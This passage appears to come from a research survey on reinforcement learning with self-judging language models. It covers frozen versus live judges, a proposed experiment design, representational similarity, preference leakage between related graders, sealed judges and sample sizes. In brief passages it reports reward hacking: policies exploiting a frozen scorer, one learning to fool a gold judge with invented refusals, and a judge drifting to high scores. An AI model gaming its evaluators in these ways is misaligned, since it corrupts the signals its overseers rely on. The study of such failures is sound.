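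A model may judge better if it has to look for evidence. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*, by Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2026), tests this on questions about people, such as whether a speaker is being sarcastic. Its method, RLCE, uses a frozen copy of the starting policy in three steps:

1. For each pair of different answers, the copy writes tests that would support one answer over the other. To separate praise from sarcasm, for example, a test might ask whether the speaker's tone contradicts the words.
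2. The copy checks each test against the recording or text.
3. An answer's score is the share of tests in its favour that hold, minus the share of tests against it that hold. The answer with the highest score earns 1 and the others earn 0.

If three of the four tests for an answer and one of the four tests against it hold, the answer's score is $0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$. RLCE merges repeated answers before comparing them, so the policy's most frequent answer gets no credit for being common.

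Ong and colleagues compared RLCE with a plain self-judge, also a frozen copy of the policy, which assessed the answers directly. Both runs started from Qwen3.5 9B, and the scores are averages over three training runs:

| Test | Start | Plain self-judge | RLCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntentQA (people's intentions in videos) | 55.3 | 57.3 | 58.5 |
| MOSEI (sentiment) | 64.9 | 67.4 | 70.9 |
| UR-FUNNY (humour) | 63.1 | 60.4 | 69.5 |
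| PrefEval (a user's preferences) | 44.7 | 46.7 | 75.4 |

The lead on IntentQA is within the variation between runs, but the other three leads exceed that variation. The same model judged in both methods, so these leads can't come from a more knowledgeable judge. However, RLCE uses more computation per verdict, and the comparison doesn't show how well a plain self-judge would do with the same amount.

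RLCE also ranked a right answer above a wrong one in 43% of the humour cases and 50% of the sentiment cases where the plain self-judge had chosen the wrong answer. There is no reported figure for how often it reversed a correct choice, but the better policies suggest that it corrected more choices than it spoiled. A model's direct verdict can therefore be wrong even when the model knows enough to correct it. Having the same model check several specific claims removes some of these errors, though it wouldn't remove those caused by a misconception that affects most of the claims.

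### Freezing the judge or letting it change

A live self-judge, which updates along with the policy, can turn a small error into a large one. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the policy gives the wrong one 55% of the time, and the judge takes a majority vote over nine samples. The wrong answer wins 62% of these votes. Once training has raised its probability to 70%, it wins 90% of them. A frozen copy of the starting policy would also have pushed the policy toward the wrong answer, but that answer would have kept winning 62% of the votes. If the right answer is more likely at the start, the same feedback makes a live judge more accurate.

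Prompted judges can also drift in ways that don't depend on the question. The Meta-Rewarding judge, for example, came to give nearly every answer a high score. An outside signal can limit this drift, such as the software tests in BSR or the preference data that URPO mixes into training.

A frozen judge can't drift, but its criteria can become outdated as the policy starts to write different answers. RLCE partly avoids this by writing new tests for the policy's latest answers while keeping the judge's weights fixed. In single runs, replacing the new tests with ones fixed at the start lowered the result from 71.7 to 69.4 on MOSEI and from 77.8 to 46.6 on PrefEval, where answers are free text and can change more. With fixed tests, RLCE did no better on PrefEval than the plain self-judge. A frozen judge may therefore need new criteria as the policy changes.

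None of these experiments compared frozen and live versions of the same self-judge when training the same policy. BSR's agreement with Kimi slipped late in training, perhaps because training had damaged the judge or because the later attempts were harder to compare. Using a frozen copy of the starting policy to judge the same late pairs would help distinguish these explanations. If the frozen copy agreed with Kimi more often than the live judge did, the live judge had probably got worse.

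## An experiment that would separate the two explanations

Replacing a self-judge with a stronger external judge changes both which model does the judging and how often its labels are right. None of the experiments described so far varied one of these while holding the other constant, so this design is a proposal. It uses tasks such as mathematics problems, where researchers know the right answers but can hide them from the judges, to measure how accurately each judge ranks the policy's own answers.

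### Crossing identity with accuracy

Suppose a frozen copy of the policy ranks 70% of the policy's answer pairs correctly, and a judge from another lineage ranks 85% correctly. The researchers would train the same policy with six sets of labels:

| Judge | 70% accuracy | 85% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy of the policy | Its own labels | Its labels with some errors corrected |
| Same lineage, different fine-tuning | Its labels, degraded | Its labels, degraded or corrected as needed |
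| Other lineage | Its labels, degraded | Its own labels |

The rows differ only in the judge's identity, and the columns only in its accuracy. The decisive comparison is in the 70% column, between the self-judge and the degraded judge from another lineage.

A frozen judge can affect training only through its labels or scores. So if the matching view is right about frozen judges, a policy must learn more from a related judge's labels than from those of an equally accurate unrelated judge, perhaps because the related judge's labels reflect distinctions the policy already makes.

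### Degrading an accurate judge

The simplest way to lower a judge's accuracy is to flip each label with probability $f$. If the external judge's accuracy is $a_E$ and the self-judge's is $a_S$, then

$$a_E(1-f) + (1-a_E)f = a_S \quad\text{gives}\quad f = \frac{a_E - a_S}{2a_E - 1}$$

With accuracies of 85% and 70%, the researchers would flip about 21% of the labels.

Random flips match how often the self-judge errs but not where. Because a self-judge tends to share the policy's misconceptions, the external judge needs a second degraded version, with its errors concentrated on the same kinds of question. Researchers can find these questions by checking which ones the starting policy usually gets wrong. In this invented example, misconceptions affect a quarter of the questions:

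| Labels | Familiar questions | Misconceptions | All | Error overlap with self-judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-judge | 86% | 22% | 70% | – |
| External judge | 86% | 82% | 85% | 0.03 |
| External, random errors | 71% | 68% | 70% | 0.01 |
| External, placed errors | 86% | 22% | 70% | 0.37 |

The last column uses a measure called error consistency, which Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extend to answer probabilities:

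$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two judges are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often this would happen by chance given their accuracies. For two judges with 70% accuracy, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$. The figures in the table assume that errors are independent within each type of question.

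The placed errors should match the self-judge's error rate on each type of question, but they should not fall on exactly the same pairs. Each pair has only two possible labels, so errors on the same pairs would reproduce the self-judge's labels, and training on them would repeat the self-judging run.

If the judges pass or fail single answers, matching them on accuracy isn't enough. When 20% of answers are right, a judge that rejects everything is 80% accurate but gives the policy no training signal. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) instead uses Youden's $J$, the share of right answers a judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts, which is zero for this judge. But $J$ doesn't show which kind of error is more common, and that can affect training. Gupta and Joshi report that in that paper's coding experiments, policies trained at $J = 0.3$ scored 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections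 and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances. The researchers should therefore match the judges on each error rate separately.

The random errors should also cluster the way the self-judge's errors do. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping the rewards of whole groups, at rates of up to 15%, lowered it by less than two points. If the self-judge usually misjudges several answers to the same question, the random errors should also affect several answers per question, with the questions chosen at random.

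*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) shows what can go wrong without such matching. Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with answer keys in which every answer was wrong. When the wrong answers were the model's own mistakes, the trained model scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than with a correct key. When they were random numbers, it scored lower than it had before training.

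The two answer keys were equally wrong but produced different rewards, so this result doesn't show that a model's own errors do less harm than random ones. A random number almost never matches the policy's answer, so the random key rewarded almost nothing, while the other key often rewarded the policy's mistakes. Zhu and Kang also had to remove 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers from an earlier dataset, mostly because those answers were correct, so anyone who injects errors should check that they are errors.

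### What each explanation predicts

The simple accuracy view is based only on how often the labels are right, while a fuller version also includes whether the policy and the judge make the same errors.

| Comparison | Simple accuracy view | Accuracy and shared errors | Matching view |
|---|---|---|---|
| External at 85% vs self-judge at 70% | External better | External better | Little or no external advantage |
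| External at 70%, random errors, vs self-judge | Equal | External better, especially in long runs | Self-judge better |
| External at 70%, placed errors, vs self-judge | Equal | Equal | Self-judge better |
| Same lineage vs other lineage, both at 70% with random errors | Equal | About equal | Same lineage better |
| Self-judge corrected to 85% vs external at 85% | Equal | External slightly better if the remaining errors are shared | Self-judge better |

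The second and third rows are most informative when read together. If the self-judge loses to random errors but ties with placed errors, shared misconceptions explain its disadvantage. If it beats both, its labels contain useful information beyond their accuracy and the broad location of their errors.

Both accuracy and matching could matter, so the sizes of their effects are as important as the signs. For example, an external judge's higher accuracy could add four points while its different lineage subtracts one. A developer would then be right to choose the external judge, even though the matching view was partly correct.

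### What to hold fixed

The first stage should use fixed prompts and a fixed set of answers from the starting policy. Every judge labels the same pairs of answers, and DPO trains a fresh copy of the policy on each judge's labels. This removes any direct effect of reward variance.

In the second stage, GRPO trains on new answers as the policy changes. The answers can no longer be identical in every run, but the prompts, number of samples and sampling settings can. The other conditions also need care:

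- **Rubric.** All judges use the same prompt and criteria. The criteria shouldn't contain the answer, since this can make weak and strong judges behave alike.
- **Preference data.** Any judges that need training learn from the same preference pairs. Otherwise a difference in data could look like an effect of lineage.
- **KL budget.** Researchers compare policies at the same KL divergence from the starting policy, as well as after the same number of steps.
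- **Compute.** The main comparison gives every judge the same number of answers to label. A separate comparison can give each judge the same computing budget, which matters to a developer because a larger judge costs more per label.

Researchers should control for reward scale separately, because a judge with widely spaced scores can train a policy faster without being more accurate. In the main GRPO runs, they can replace each judge's scores with ranks within the group, so that groups without ties have the same variance. A second set of runs can use the original scores, rescaled so that every judge has the same average within-prompt variance on the starting policy's answers. For both sets, they should report the raw variance and how often a judge gives every answer in a group the same score. To make a judge that gives scores less accurate, they can swap the scores of two answers in a group,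 which leaves the group's variance unchanged.

Accuracies that match at the start can diverge as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that caught 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% from stronger ones. Researchers therefore need to keep measuring the judges and adjusting the share of flipped labels. Egashira and colleagues measured error rates without extra sampling by using the 256 answers that the policy generated at each training step. With 256 independent judgments, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 2.9 points, so combining judgments from several steps would be better.

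### Frozen and live judges

A live self-judge keeps up with the policy and also shares its weights. To separate these effects, a further experiment would compare a frozen self-judge, a live self-judge, a frozen external judge and an external judge that researchers update during training. At each update, both changing judges would learn from the same newly labelled answers. The benefit of sharing weights while learning is then

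$$\big(\text{live self} - \text{frozen self}\big) - \big(\text{updated external} - \text{frozen external}\big)$$

where each term is the trained policy's score. If updating adds three points with the self-judge and three with the external judge, the difference is zero, and being up to date explains the whole benefit.

These runs must be long. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that rewarded a policy for confidence in its own answers. The policy began exploiting a frozen scorer near step 100, while a live scorer held up for 150 steps. In longer experiments by other groups, live scorers collapsed too. One study found that every reward based only on the model's own outputs eventually collapsed, by about step 1,000 even in the most stable settings. A comparison that stopped at step 150 could therefore favour the live judge simply because it had not failed yet.

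### Measuring representational similarity

A shared lineage is only a rough sign that two models represent answers similarly. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing networks, measures the similarity more directly. The formula given earlier can be rewritten to compare how similar every two texts are within each model. If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ are the judge's and the policy's internal vectors for the same $n$ prompts and answers, these similarities are the entries of $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures how well the two sets agree:

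$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)}{(n-1)^2}$$

where $H = I - \frac1n \mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$ subtracts averages. CKA is this value divided by the geometric mean of $\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)$ and $\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)$, which removes the effect of each model's overall scale.

Plain CKA can be badly misleading for language models because they have thousands of features per layer. For two unrelated sets of $p$ random features measured on $n$ texts, its value is about $p/(n+p)$, which is 0.80 with 4,096 features and 1,000 texts. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) therefore uses a debiased version, which is based on an unbiased estimate of HSIC and is close to zero for unrelated features.

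Corrections can also make alignment look too low. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that a common estimator can give very low values for perfectly aligned representations when it uses only a sample of texts and neurons. Recording every unit in a layer reduces this risk but requires access to both models' weights. *RL's Razor* (2025) describes a variant that counts only texts that are near neighbours in both models, which would be a useful check. Researchers should choose the layers before seeing the training results, because with dozens of layers, some will correlate with the gains by chance.

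A high CKA doesn't itself support the matching view, because similar models may also differ in how accurately they judge each other's answers. The question is whether similarity predicts the policy's gain after allowing for accuracy and reward variance. For policy $p$ and judge $j$, a suitable regression is

$$\text{gain}_{pj} = \alpha_p + \delta_j + \beta_1\,\text{accuracy}_{pj} + \beta_2\,\text{variance}_{pj} + \beta_3\,\text{CKA}_{pj} + \varepsilon_{pj}$$

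The term $\alpha_p$ allows some policies to improve more than others regardless of the judge, and $\delta_j$ allows some judges to be better for every policy. The matching view predicts that $\beta_3$ is positive. Four policies and six judges would give 24 combinations from which to estimate 12 coefficients, which is about the minimum for a useful test. Each judge should be close to some of the policies and distant from others.

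This analysis can follow Goel and colleagues, who had nine judges mark answers from 39 models without an answer key and compared the marks with how similar each model's mistakes were to the judge's. After they controlled for the answering model's accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65. Adding error overlap to the regression above would show whether an apparent effect of similar features comes from similar mistakes.

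They also found some evidence against matching in ordinary fine-tuning on labels. Across 12 pairs of models, a strong model learned more from a weaker model's labels on tasks where the two models' mistakes differed more. The result may not hold for preference training, but it suggests that $\beta_3$ could be negative.

### Graders that favour their relatives

The main measure of success should be correct answers or passed tests on new problems. For open-ended writing, people should compare the answers without knowing which judge trained each policy. A model can help with grading, but it should be unrelated to every training judge.

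In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much a related grader can distort a comparison. They fine-tuned small models on answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B, then had these larger models grade the small models' answers. If the grader that taught a small model gives it a 60% win rate and another grader gives it 40%, the average is 50%, and the related grader's figure is 20% above that average. The preference leakage score averages this excess over the two small models in a comparison.

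With GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers and Mistral 7B as the student, the scores were:

| Relation between teacher and grader | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher fine-tuned on the grader's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The effect wasn't universal. Mistral's score was close to zero when the two teachers were GPT-4o and Llama. The effect was also smaller, at 5.2%, when the teachers supplied preference labels for DPO. But near a 50% win rate, 5.2% corresponds to 2.6 points, about as large as the differences between many training judges.

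Graders can favour similar models even without this kind of training. In Goel and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers correct but 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. One reason, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), is that a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it makes the same mistake as the answering model.

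A larger panel doesn't solve the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine language models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. A single strong grader isn't enough either, since a policy trained by Liu and colleagues learned to fool the gold judge with invented refusals.

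The experiment also needs two control runs, one with correct labels and one with random labels. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Models from other families gained little or got worse with random rewards. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but Qwen's training data may have included the test problems. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. At least one policy should therefore come from another family, and the test problems should be newer than every model in the experiment.

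### A sealed judge

Choosing which checkpoint to keep can undo these precautions. If each run keeps the checkpoint that its training judge scores highest, a run whose policy exploits the judge may keep a bad one. In *Keep or Roll Back?*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) give this decision to a sealed judge, whose test cases and scores stay hidden from the training process. They tested it on policies that control robot arms and cars.

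They split the difference between the gain that the training judge reports and the gain that the sealed judge finds into two parts:

$$\text{reported} - \text{sealed} = \underbrace{(\text{reported} - \text{true gain on training cases})}_{\text{judge error}} + \underbrace{(\text{true gain on training cases} - \text{sealed})}_{\text{transfer gap}}$$

If the gain is ten points when scored by the judge, six when the same problems are scored with the answer key, and two on the sealed problems, then judge error accounts for four points and the transfer gap for another four. A more accurate judge can reduce only the judge error.

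In one round of training, the robot arm's own success classifier accepted 65 of 196 failed attempts. In driving, even a perfectly accurate judge limited to the training loop's own test scenes would have kept 8 of 15 policies that did worse in an unseen city. On pairs of driving policies for which Huang and colleagues knew the true change, the sealed test accepted 11 of 12 real gains and none of 59 losses.

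For a language model, the sealed judge could be an answer key for unseen problems and human raters for writing. Experimenters would use half of the sealed prompts to choose which checkpoint to keep and the other half to compute the final scores.

### How many prompts and seeds

Many of the differences between judges in earlier experiments were only one to three points. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts. If each comparison is simply a win or a loss, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of

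$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{805}} \approx 0.018$$

or 1.8 points. If researchers compare two policies as though they had answered different prompts, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt2$ times as large, or 2.5 points. The 95% interval is then about five points on either side.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends subtracting the two policies' scores prompt by prompt. Prompts that are easy for one policy tend to be easy for the other, and taking differences removes that shared variation:

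$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their scores. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the standard error from 2.5 to 1.8 points. This agrees with a rule of thumb from Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, that a paired difference is usually about as noisy as one model's score.

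That is still too much noise to detect a two-point gap reliably. An 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level requires a standard error of about 0.7 points, or around 4,900 prompts. Sampling several answers per prompt can reduce the number of prompts needed. Wang found that randomness in the answers usually contributes more noise than the choice of questions. If it contributes two-thirds of the variance, averaging eight answers per prompt leaves $1/3 + (2/3)/8 \approx 42\%$ of the variance, and about 2,000 prompts are enough.

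Adding test prompts doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. If runs that differ only in their random seed have a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 1.4 points, even with unlimited test prompts. Using five seeds per condition reduces it to 0.6 points. Running several seeds also helps reveal intermittent failures. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which 5 of 10 runs using the same judge collapsed. If each run had a 50% risk of collapse, three runs would all look healthy one time in eight.

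The six cells of the design, the version with placed errors and the two controls make nine conditions. Running each condition with five seeds and two policies takes 90 runs per training method. If this is too expensive, the self-judge and the two degraded versions of the external judge should come first, since those 30 runs test the main disagreement.

Since the simple accuracy view predicts equal results in several comparisons, failing to find a difference isn't enough to confirm it. The researchers should decide beforehand which differences are too small to matter, for example anything under two points, and call two judges equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for the difference falls within that range. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such limits, along with a null test that compares two samples from the same model. Two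 batches of self-judging runs with different seeds could serve as the null test in this experiment. If they appear to differ, the error bars are probably too narrow. That paper cites an estimate that typical evaluation pipelines understate standard errors by 40 to 60%.
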